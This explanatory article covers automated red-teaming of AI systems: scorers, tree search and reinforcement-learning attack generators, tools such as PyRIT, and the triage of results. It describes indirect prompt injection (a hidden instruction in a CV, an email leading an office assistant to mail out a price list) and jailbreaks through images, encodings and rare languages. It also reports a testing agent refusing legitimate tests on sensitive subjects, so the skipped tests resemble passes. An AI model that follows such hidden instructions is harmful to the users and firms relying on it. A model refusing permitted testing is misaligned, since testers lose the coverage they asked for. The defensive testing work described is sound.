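# Using automated AI security testing to direct human red teams and penetration testers

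## AI systems as targets, and who tests them

AI security testing is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to learn what a real attacker could do with it. The system may be a bare model, such as the one behind a chatbot, or an application that connects a model to email, files and other software. Programs now do much of the attacking by sending the system many probes and passing each response to a scorer. A probe is one automated test input, or a family of them aimed at one weakness. A scorer is the rule, program or model that classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. People then have to assess how much the successes matter.

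Suppose a tool runs overnight against a company's AI assistant and marks 600 attempts as successful, and two testers have a week to review them. If each result takes twenty minutes to reproduce and understand, all 600 would take 200 hours, and the testers have about 80 between them. Some of the results are surely scoring mistakes, and many will be the same weakness in different wording. Others are genuine but harmless. Perhaps three or four could, with a few days' work, become a way of stealing the company's documents, but the testers can't tell which ones from the raw output.

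Automated testing tools can produce more output than people can handle, a problem web security had before AI security did. OWASP's *Limitations of Fully Automated Scanning*, an archived wiki page from a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, describes automated tools as producing "an endless stream of work". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 AI red-teaming tools and related resources and similarly warned that the amount of material in a tool's log may overwhelm the people who have to interpret and act on it.

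### What each kind of test can establish

Automated scans, penetration tests, red-team exercises and benchmarks establish different things, but they are easy to confuse because all four can involve sending hostile text to a model.

A penetration test is an authorised, scoped attempt to find and prove exploitable weaknesses in a system. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes it from a scan in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). A scanner checks only whether a vulnerability may exist, while a penetration tester exploits the vulnerability to confirm it. A lead is an automated result that someone has checked and grouped with others like it, and that a tester might pursue, so the 600 overnight successes are not yet leads. A finding is a weakness that a tester has reproduced and tied to a concrete harm.

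A red team is a group of people who act as an attacker to find out what harm they can make a system do. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for staff who modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The same person may well do both red teaming and penetration testing. A penetration test gives the client proof of weaknesses within an agreed scope, while a red team gives an account of what a particular adversary could achieve.

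A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring method, so that models can be compared. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or sometimes of test tasks, on which an attack succeeds. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) distinguish the work of Microsoft's AI red team from benchmarking, because a benchmark measures harms somebody has already defined, whereas people exploring a new system can find harms that aren't in any dataset. They also think the two are complementary, since a red team's discoveries can be turned into later benchmarks.

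Not everyone uses the words this way. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover nearly all of the above. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found that they differed in purpose, method and what they disclosed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists an attack model, a judge model and a target as the components of automated red teaming, with no person among them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that such approaches blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described red teaming as simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while a risk manager described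 it as checking in advance for harmful content. A company that orders "red teaming" without asking which of these it will get may expect a demonstrated break-in and receive a table of scores.

### Why an AI system is awkward to test

Conventional software usually gives the same output for the same input. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the software around it usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. The same attack prompt can therefore succeed in one run and fail in the next without any change to the system, a property called non-determinism. A single trial does not show how often an attack works, so testers need to measure its success rate over repeated trials.

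An attack on an AI model can have a reproducible success rate even when a single outcome is not reproducible, so the trade outlet SC Media goes too far when it concludes from the variation in outcomes that standard methods cannot produce a reproducible exploit. An attacker who can send fifty emails does not need all fifty to work. Measuring a success rate is slower than sending a prompt once, but it is feasible. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt fifty times and labelled the resulting pictures by hand.

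An attack on an assistant can also be written in ordinary language and look like a polite request, whereas an attack on a web form tends to contain odd characters that a filter can look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple hand-written prompts often work as well as, and sometimes better than, methods that compute an optimised input from the model's internals. Attacks therefore take little effort, and blocklists are a weak defence. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautions against filters for known bad phrases because an attacker has endless ways to say the same thing.

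It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. If a chatbot gives a distressed user a cold or careless reply, someone needs a detailed policy to decide whether the reply was harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that even when a response is plainly harmful, testers may not know how likely it is to recur or why that prompt produced it. Traditional security flaws, by contrast, are usually reproducible and explainable, and their severity is easy to assess. The contrast is weaker for AI systems that can act. Testers can check the mail log to confirm whether an assistant sent a file to an outside address, though whether the file mattered is still open to argument.

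The harm an attack can do depends on what the model can reach. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a language model used as a creative-writing aid with the same model used to summarise patient records, where the risk is greater. For systems that call tools (functions through which a model's output triggers actions in other software), David C's rule is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. Testing the model on its own cannot show how much harm an attack could do in a particular system.

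### The weaknesses testers look for

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Bullwinkel's team found one that worked on a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused text requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the testers overlaid similar instructions on an image.

Prompt injection is an attack on an application built around a model. The application combines the developer's instructions to the model with other text, some of it from people the developer has no reason to trust. In direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in data the system reads, such as an email, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs, where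 a candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate never uses the tool, and the victim is the recruiter running it, who may have done nothing unusual.

The attack works because a language model has no separate channel for instructions. It receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the stranger's CV as one run of text, and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can reduce the risk by marking the untrusted part or training the model to give it less weight, but David C argues that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and other text that the technology itself does not make. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old type of flaw that lets an attacker trick a program into misusing its privileges on the attacker's behalf.

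The software around the model can also have conventional flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application that relied on an outdated media component. An attacker could upload a malicious video file to make the server send requests to internal resources that outsiders cannot reach, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. The attack involved no prompt, and updating and isolating the component dealt with the flaw.

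Testers can miss flaws outside their own background, whether that is AI or conventional security. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component and none of the cyber papers did, while the AI papers left out standard stages such as scanning and vulnerability analysis. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on flaws in models. The gap between the two sets of papers is large, but published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do. Microsoft's team, for example, tests for both kinds of flaw.

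Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming and cybersecurity red teaming to merge, because attackers exploit the weakest link whether or not it is AI. They also report the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The opposing view has some merit for a chatbot whose main risk is what it tells vulnerable people, since psychologists may be more useful there than network specialists. It looks much weaker for an assistant with access to files and email, because a successful attack is likely to pass through both the model and the ordinary software.

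### Attack paths, and an office assistant

An attack path is a chain with five parts: an attacker, an entry point that gives them access, one or more weaknesses, an action that the system takes, and the resulting harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a similar scheme, but their "actor" can also be someone with no bad intent, such as an ordinary user who encounters a failure by accident.

In one operation, the testers first used prompts in a language poorly represented in training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to get the system to write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Leaking function names is a minor problem on its own, but here it made the theft possible.

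Now take an invented case. A company gives its staff an office assistant that reads email, calendar invitations and company documents, and can send messages in an employee's name. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's post, the assistant reads the new emails and looks up any documents they mention. It resembles an example that CSET uses to explain threat models (descriptions of a system, its likely attackers and the harms they might cause). Two of its attack paths look like this:

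| Part | The leaked price list | The payroll file |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who knows an employee's email address | An employee with an ordinary account |
| Entry point | An email that the assistant reads while summarising the inbox | The assistant's chat window |
| Weakness | The model follows instructions hidden in the email, and the assistant can write to any address without approval | The document search ignores file permissions, and a direct prompt injection overrides the developer's rule against discussing pay |
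| Action | The assistant finds the confidential price list and sends it to the outsider | The assistant retrieves the payroll file and quotes from it |
| Harm | The company's prices reach a competitor | An employee learns what colleagues earn |

Each attack path works only if both of its weaknesses are present. If the company requires an employee to approve every message to an outside address, the model may follow hidden instructions as readily as before, but the price list stays inside the company unless the employee approves the message. If an engineer fixes the permissions on the document search, the employee's injection still works but yields nothing. A tool that tests only the model would report the same successes before and after either fix.

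Conversely, moving the hidden instructions from an email to a calendar invitation changes the entry point but leaves the rest of the attack the same. A tool that tries thirty wordings in each could report sixty successes that are all one problem for the person who has to fix it.

### The parallel with web scanners, and its limits

In web security, scanners took over the routine probing while human testers kept the work of judging flaws and combining them, which looks like a natural model for testing AI systems. A web scanner crawls a site for places that accept input, sends each one values likely to trigger known flaws, and examines the pages that come back. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can’t Pentest*, tried eleven scanners on a photo-selling site they had built with sixteen deliberate vulnerabilities, and found that the tools overlooked whole classes of flaw. One of the sixteen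 was a discount coupon that a customer could apply repeatedly until the order cost nothing. A tester has to know what a coupon is for to recognise this as a flaw. NIST's guide adds that several low-risk weaknesses can combine into a serious one, so a scanner that rates each of them low may leave the assessor falsely confident. OWASP's web testing guide, the *WSTG*, places the most serious problems deep in an application's business logic and custom design, and notes that a tool runs quickly but each potential problem takes time to verify.

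The parallel is weaker for interpreting results. A web scanner can often rely on a definite sign, such as a database error message in the returned page, yet NIST still warned of high false positive rates. Deciding whether a paragraph of English gives dangerous help is harder, so more of a scorer's output will need rechecking.

The evidence about scanners is also old. The tools of 2008 and 2010 relied largely on fixed signatures and simple rules. CSET notes that some current tools use one AI system to attack another. The attacking system can change its approach based on the replies it gets. Crawlers could not combine weaknesses sixteen years ago, but that does not mean the work will always require humans.

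The comparison is most misleading about repair. SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, can be fixed with a parameterised query, which stops the database from treating the input as an instruction. David C reports that these attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. Sinha and colleagues add that conventional security also has unfixable flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weakness in modern processors, and that the industry copes by blocking known exploits and adding layers of defence. Prompt injection seems to be this kind of flaw. While a developer can be expected to remove an SQL injection once a tester proves it, a tester who proves the price-list attack should expect the model to remain open to some other wording. It would be better to recommend that the assistant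 no longer be allowed to write to strangers unsupervised.

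## What an automated testing tool does and reports

An automated testing tool repeats a short routine thousands of times. It takes an objective, writes an attack, often changes the wording, sends the attack to the target, collects the response, scores it and stores the result. Tools differ mostly in how they choose the next attack. This method largely determines which weaknesses a tool can find and how reassured a tester should be when it finds none.

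### One attempt from objective to score

For the price-list attack on the office assistant, "leak confidential data" is too vague an objective because it gives the scorer nothing definite to check. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents (models that carry out a task by calling tools over several steps), defines success by the action the agent takes. In one example, the user asks for a polite reply to the latest email, and the attack succeeds only if the agent posts a specified phrase in a particular channel of the company's chat service. A second criterion checks whether the agent also sent the reply.

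A tester could write the price-list objective the same way. She would plant an invented product code in a copy of the price list, have a pretend employee ask for a summary of the morning's post, and count the attack as a success if an email containing the code reached an outside address.

The attack generator then takes a hostile email from a stored list or asks a language model to write one. Next, the tool may apply a transformation, which changes the form of the attack but keeps its aim. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system with more than 450 transformations. Some follow a fixed rule, such as Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. Others ask a model to translate the request or rewrite it as role play. The rule-based ones are fast and always give the same output for the same input,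 while the model-written ones read more like something a person would send. Developers do most of their safety training in ordinary English, so a model that refuses a request in English may accept it in encoded form or in a less common language.

A testing tool can easily deliver an attack to a chatbot by typing what a user would type. For the price-list attack, the hostile email must already be in the inbox among genuine emails when the employee makes her harmless request. *AgentRedBench* lets the tester fill a mock mailbox beforehand. A tool that pasted the hostile email into the chat window would be testing direct prompt injection, and the company would learn little about the danger from outsiders.

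The assistant may return a good summary while also emailing the price list to a stranger, so the testing tool has to record the assistant's tool calls as well as its text. The scorer then compares this record with the objective. For the price list, the scorer can be a few lines of code that search outgoing mail for the planted product code. For a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the scorer is usually another model with a written rubric, and it makes mistakes.

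Many tools also assign a severity rating. The system that Dheekonda and colleagues describe scores each response from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, then combines that score with the category of the goal to set the severity. A score of 0.9 or more is rated critical for a credential leak but high for a biased job advert. The formula doesn't account for what the company stands to lose, so a leaked password for an empty test account would also be rated critical.

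### The record a tester works from

A tester who opens the results on Monday morning has only what the tool stored. The summary usually shows the best attack and the response to it, which is enough for a slide. She needs more than that to reproduce the attack:

| What the record should hold | What the tester does with it |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, with failed attempts | Sees which step mattered, and how many tries the success took |
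| The attack before and after transformation | Separates the technique from its wording |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Confirms that the price list left the company, and where it went |
| Target version: the model, the developer's instructions, the connected tools and their permissions | Rebuilds the same system, or notices that it has changed |
| Settings, such as how much randomness the model used | Repeats the attempt under the same conditions |
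| The scorer's verdict and its reason | Spots an obvious scoring mistake without rereading everything |

The target version is the easiest of these to neglect. The model may stay the same from Monday to Friday while a colleague removes the assistant's access to the price list. If Monday's attack fails on Friday and the record includes only the model, the tester can't tell whether the attack was a fluke or somebody has fixed the problem.

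Failed attempts matter because successes are often hard to repeat. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) replayed attacks that had already worked on two OpenAI models. On average, an attack succeeded again about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and about 43% on o4-mini, but the success rate for the whole set of attacks varied by less than two percentage points between runs. One failed retry is therefore not enough reason for a tester to discard a recorded success.

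Keeping the record is also risky. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, a consultancy's review of one such tool, warns that the stored data includes harmful prompts, harmful responses and possibly leaked information. It recommends an isolated environment with access controls. Otherwise, a company that tests whether its assistant leaks the payroll file could end up with a copy of that file in its test logs.

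### Fixed probe sets

The simplest tool sends a prepared list of attacks to the target and checks each response. It needs only a scorer and access to the target. As with a benchmark, a team can use it to compare two models or two versions of the same model.

A fixed list of prompts becomes a weaker test as developers train against it and attackers adopt new methods. Gautam and colleagues sent several well-known public sets of prompts, unaltered, to eleven models. On GPT-4.1-mini, prompts from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, succeeded 0.2% of the time, and those from HarmBench, a later set, succeeded 3.5% of the time. Prompts that the researchers' own method had recently evolved against related models succeeded 88% of the time. A tester who had run only AdvBench and HarmBench would have thought GPT-4.1-mini very well defended.

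Results from a fixed set of attacks are good evidence of how a system handles those attacks, but not of how it would handle an attacker who reads the refusal and tries something else.

### Search that rewrites failed attempts

In the second design, a language model plays the attacker. It reads the target's response and the score, then writes a better attempt. In its plainest form this is one long conversation between attacker and target. A tree search follows several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones, a step known as pruning. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is the best-known version. The general procedure is short, and the numbers here are only for illustration:

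1. Ask the attacking model for three new versions of each attack still in play, starting from a single attack.
2. Discard any version that has drifted away from the objective.
3. Send the rest to the target and score each response.
4. Stop if a response meets the success criterion.
5. Otherwise keep the four highest-scoring attacks, along with the target's responses, and return to step 1. Give up after ten rounds.

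The tool sends at most 108 attacks this way. Without pruning, the tenth round alone would need 59,049.

A search like this needs an attacking model that will write attacks, a budget for many queries, and a scorer that can distinguish a near miss from a flat refusal. The scorer causes the most trouble. If it gives every response a zero, step 5 chooses at random. If it scores too generously, the search will find whatever the scorer overrates and produce many high-scoring but useless attacks.

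Search also tends to repeat itself, because the quickest way to another success is usually a small change to the last one. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, counter this by requiring minimum levels of diversity and coverage. They define coverage as the share of threat categories in which at least one attack scored above a threshold. With their six categories, a run that finds 200 variants of one data leak and nothing else has a coverage of one sixth, the same as a run that finds the leak once. The coverage requirement helps keep the search from missing whole categories, but it can still produce many variants of one attack within a category unless the diversity requirement prevents it.

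### Training the attack generator

A third design trains the attacking model itself, so that it gets better at attacking in general instead of starting over for each new case, as search does. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different attacks and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward is 1 if the target follows the injected instruction and 0 if it doesn't.

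Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, show why this fails against a strong defence, and how to repair it. They begin with a standard method called GRPO, in which the model writes a batch of attacks for the same case and training compares each attack with the rest of the batch:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attack in a batch of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Against a good defence, most batches fail entirely. When an attack does succeed, the model tends to copy that attack's wording until all its attacks look alike, and it stops exploring before it has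 found anything that works broadly.

Yin and colleagues make two changes. When the variety of the model's output falls below a set level, they add a reward for variety, which is larger when successes are rarer. They also multiply the advantage of rare successes, by a factor of up to five in their example, so that the failures don't drown them out. They then attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model built to resist prompt injection, on thirteen benchmarks. The figures are average success rates for a single attempt:

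| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 4% to 7% |
| Tree search (TAP) | 11% |
| Best search method tried | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard GRPO | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning, with only the multiplier | 9% |
| Reinforcement learning, with only the variety reward | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning, with both | 87% |

The attacker was trained on only 100 cases, all from one of the thirteen benchmarks. With ten attempts per case, it succeeded almost every time.

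This design needs more than the others do: a model the team can retrain, the hardware to retrain it, practice cases, and a target that accepts a large number of queries. A low success rate can also partly reflect the attacker's limited training, not just the target's defences. On AgentDojo, which simulates workplace, banking and travel tasks and checks what changed in the simulated accounts, the attacker succeeded in 24% of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. After the researchers retrained the attacker on a wider range of tasks, the rate against the same model rose to 52%.

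### Searching over attack programs

Each of these designs keeps part of its method fixed. TAP can reword an attack repeatedly, but it can't replace tree search with another approach. AutoRISE, which Gautam and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets a coding agent rewrite the attack program itself.

The agent reads the results of the previous round, forms a guess about why the score moved, and edits the program. A separate evaluation program, which the agent may not touch, runs the new version for five minutes against the targets. Three models from different companies judge each response, and two of the three have to agree before an attack counts as a success. If the overall score rises the edit stays, and otherwise the agent goes back to the previous version. The score is:

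score = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × diversity + 0.1 × novelty + 0.1 × coverage of harm categories + 0.1 × coverage of targets

Raising the success rate by ten percentage points adds 0.06 to the score, and going from four of the eight harm categories to all eight adds 0.05. An agent that found one excellent trick and kept repeating it would miss a good part of the score.

To test whether rewriting the program helps, the researchers ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for thirty rounds each. One could change only numerical settings, one could also add new attack templates, and one could change anything. Over the last thirteen rounds, their success rates averaged 46%, 64% and 79%. Their best single rounds reached 55%, 83% and 85%, so at its peak the unrestricted agent did only slightly better than the one that could add templates. But being able to change anything let the agent keep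 producing fresh attacks. Each new template produced fresh attacks for only one or two rounds before they began to resemble the old ones, whereas the unrestricted agent could build programs that combined techniques or chose a technique to suit the type of harm. The researchers acknowledge that these results come from a single target.

The headline claim is that the agent beat the strongest public attack set by 17 percentage points, averaged over five models it had never practised on. One of the five, GPT-4.1-mini, is closely related to a model it did practise on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the lead falls to 8.5 points, and the public set did slightly better on one of the remaining four, Kimi-K2.5. In a second run, the agent practised on two better-defended OpenAI models and reached 12% on one and 27% on the other. It reached 8.5% on GPT-5.2, which it had not seen. These rates are low, but the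 best public set reached only 1.4% on GPT-5.2.

Together, the two runs cost $116 and took about fifteen hours, and they required no model training or human labelling. The first run produced 579 successful jailbreaks for $41, or about seven cents each. Finding an attack at that price costs far less than paying a tester to read it. More than half the money went on the judges.

### Agents that choose and run the attacks

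In the last design, the tester states a goal in plain language, and an agent picks attacks and transformations from a catalogue, writes a script to run them, collects the scores and drafts a report. The tester can then ask the agent to try something else without repeating the setup. Unlike the agent in AutoRISE, which invents attack methods, this one mostly selects from methods people have already written.

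Dheekonda and colleagues describe an automated testing platform sold by their employer, Dreadnode. They had the platform's agent attack Meta's Llama Scout model, giving it 68 goals involving harmful content and bias. The agent used three types of attack, including TAP, with four transformations and with none. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials, without anyone writing code. They report an attack success rate of about 85%.

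The paper gives no formula for the 85% figure, but it matches the platform's 573 recorded "findings" divided by 674 attacks. The same results include 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial jailbreaks and 253 refusals. If each finding stands for one attack, at least 152 findings must be attacks that the target refused, and exactly 152 findings have low severity. Counting only full and partial jailbreaks gives 62%, and counting only full ones gives 59.5%. The paper also reports rates of 96%, 100% and 100% for the three types of attack. These can't average out at 85%, so they presumably count goals instead of attacks.

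The platform creates each of the 573 records as soon as the scorer grades the response, so none of them is yet a finding in the sense penetration testers use. A person can reclassify a result later, and the platform then recalculates the totals.

Even the 59.5% figure is weak evidence about a current system. Meta released Llama Scout in April 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that success against a mid-size open model of that age is a poor guide to today's strongest models. The same model, Kimi K2, was both attacker and judge, so any misunderstanding about what counts as harmful would affect both the attacks and the judging. All 68 goals were about what the model would write, so the study doesn't show whether the agent could find a route to the price list.

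It is plausible that the agent turns weeks of work into hours, but the study didn't measure this. Nobody gave the same 68 goals to an experienced tester with ordinary tools, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They also say that the three hours covered a small part of the catalogue and that a full assessment takes days.

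Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because the model behind it classifies the tester's goal as harmful. Models with strong safety training do this for sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, and he gave this as the reason for choosing Kimi. The missing tests therefore tend to be on the subjects a company most wants to test. A refused test also produces no failures, so on a dashboard it can look much like a test that the target passed. The tester should compare the goals she requested with the goals the agent ran.

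### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

Most practical work in this field uses garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo or a similar tool. All three are open source, and none fits neatly into a single design. garak is a scanner with a large library of probes, and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes some as static and others as dynamic or adaptive. PyRIT is a library of parts that a tester assembles in Python. It can send a fixed list of prompts or run a tree search that uses several models together. Promptfoo keeps its tests in configuration files. According to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*, a team writes prompts, expected outputs and grading criteria, and can rerun the tests before each update. Promptfoo can also generate its own attacks.

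| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | NVIDIA | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Main use | Broad scan of a model for known kinds of weakness | Attacks that a red team scripts for a particular target | Repeated tests of an application during development |
| Closest design | Fixed probes, some adaptive | Fixed prompts or search, as the tester chooses | Fixed test cases plus generated attacks |
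| Latest release | 0.17.1 (16 October 2026) | 1.1.0 (4 September 2026) | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) |

The release dates come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), last updated on 9 November. The version matters more than usual for PyRIT because version 1.0, released on 24 July 2026, renamed many of its parts and changed how it stores conversations. Rubinlake therefore warns that older scripts and saved results need converting. Version 1.0 also added some attack techniques from garak, so the two tools now overlap a little more.

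OpenAI announced this year that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the company's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents in business. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) dates the announcement to 9 March, and Agent Security Index now lists Promptfoo as part of OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promise that Promptfoo will remain open source.

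All three owners therefore have a stake in the results. OpenAI and Microsoft sell AI systems that customers test with these tools, and NVIDIA sells the hardware that such systems run on. That is a reason not to accept an owner's test of its own product as independent, though it doesn't suggest that the tools are rigged, and anyone can read the open code to see which attacks they send. Dreadnode has the opposite interest because it sells a competing product, and its paper describes all three tools as slow and demanding to use. Dheekonda does know the competition, since he helped to create PyRIT.

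Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) is a more independent assessment, published by an industry association. It rates PyRIT highly for sending attacks in bulk, holding long adversarial conversations and keeping logs, but finds that it falls well short for testing agents. PyRIT reads what the model writes, and cannot by itself observe which tools an agent calls or what the agent has stored in its memory. It tests one target at a time, so it can't follow an attack that passes from one agent to another. It also has no built-in way to detect an agent's behaviour drifting during a long conversation. The assessment came out a month before PyRIT 1.0, so some of this may have changed.

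For the office assistant, the first gap is the serious one. PyRIT could deliver the hostile email and receive an ordinary summary of the morning's post, and a scorer that read only the summary would record a failed attack even if the assistant had sent out the price list. A scorer could also record a false success, because a model's reply may state that it has sent a file when it has no means of sending anything. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that testers have to connect PyRIT to the agent's own activity logs to learn what the agent did. Somebody has to match each attack to the tool calls that followed it, and a team should build that link before the overnight run, because otherwise the morning's list of successes may omit the most important one.

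## Checking and grouping the raw results

Before treating a tool's successes as leads on separate weaknesses, a tester has to remove the scoring mistakes and group the attacks that differ only in wording.

### What scorer errors do to the count

Suppose a tool makes 2,000 attempts against the office assistant, and 100 of them really succeed. The scorer catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures:

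| | Flagged as a success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real failures | 38 | 1,862 | 1,900 |
| Total | 128 | 1,872 | 2,000 |

The tool reports 128 successes, of which 90, or 70%, are real. The other 38 are false positives, because the scorer wrongly flags 2% of the 1,900 failed attempts. The share of false positives is higher for a well-defended system. If only 10 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, the same scorer flags 9 of them along with about 40 failures, so roughly four flags in five are wrong.

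A high rate of agreement with human judges can hide this problem. The invented scorer is correct on 1,952 of the 2,000 attempts, or 97.6%, but a scorer that never flagged anything would still be correct on 95%. *RedDarwin* (2026), a paper on automated jailbreaking, reports that its model-based scorer agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 responses. That agreement is good, but it doesn't show how many of the scorer's flags would be real successes in a scan where successes are rare.

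### How accurate the scorers are

The invented scorer turns out to be realistic. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models to eight scorers. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and counted 48 real successes. The results for four of the scorers were:

| Scorer | Flags | Real successes flagged | Failures flagged | Real successes missed |
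|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 27 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 45 | 35 |

Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, flagged 94% of the successes and wrongly flagged 2% of the failures. About 69% of its flags were correct, nearly the same share as in the invented example.

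The mistakes were concentrated in certain subjects. OpenAI Moderation scores the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests. A scorer like this can make testers miss a whole type of attack, which is worse than missing a random tenth of the successful attacks.

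Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as harm. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two scorers flagged it for violence and two others classed it as parody. Another annotator might also have labelled some of the 1,040 responses differently. The scorer closest to the human labels was a model whose prompt listed criteria for harm and asked for a yes or no. The eight scorers disagreed on only 112 responses, but those contained 39 of the 48 real successes, which may be the most useful result for a tester. A team could run several cheap scorers and read the responses they disagree on first.

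The choice of scorer can change which of two models looks more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of tasks against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based scorer. Under a model-based scorer, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

The scoring method can also change which attack looks strongest. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into less common languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, put the success rate at 96.0%. A model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was put it at 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the three target models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They had no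 human labels for the whole set, so the true rate may not be 2.7%. But testers who trusted the keyword count could have spent a lot of time on translation attacks that mostly failed.

Other measurements are less encouraging than the one for Llama Guard 3. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which studies jailbreaks that unfold over long conversations, had two doctoral students label 279 conversations and estimated that its scorer wrongly flagged about 12% of failures and missed about 15% of successes. At those rates, the 2,000 attempts would produce 313 flags, of which 85, or 27%, would be real successes.

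*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most negative assessment of model-based scorers. Measured against 6,642 human labels, they did only slightly better than chance on average. That average doesn't describe an ordinary scan, because people labelled only responses that another automated scorer had already flagged. This left out most of the easy refusals, which make up most of a scan and which any scorer gets right. The result is still a warning about flagged responses, which are the ones testers have to read.

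Model-based scorers can also give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if ten separate evaluations all came back harmful, and success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single evaluation. Turning off the scorer's randomness eliminated the drop. The study used only ten prompts, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Turning off the randomness makes a scorer consistent, though it may then repeat the same mistake every time. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts can also miss real successes. If a scorer correctly labels a real success as harmful 90% of the time, independently on each evaluation, all ten verdicts will be correct only 35% of the time.

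### Estimating the errors by hand

The scan of the office assistant flagged 128 attempts and left 1,872 unflagged, but the testers don't yet know how many in either group are real successes. To estimate this, they have to read some of both. Reading only the flagged attempts would show how many flags are false, but not how many successes went unflagged. The 6,642 labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have this limitation.

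The two testers first write down what counts as a success so that they apply the same rule. They read all 128 flagged attempts and find 90 real successes. They then read a random sample of 300 of the 1,872 unflagged attempts and find two more. This suggests the scorer missed about 12 in total, so it seems to catch about 88% of real successes. At two minutes per attempt, the reading takes about 14 of the testers' 80 hours.

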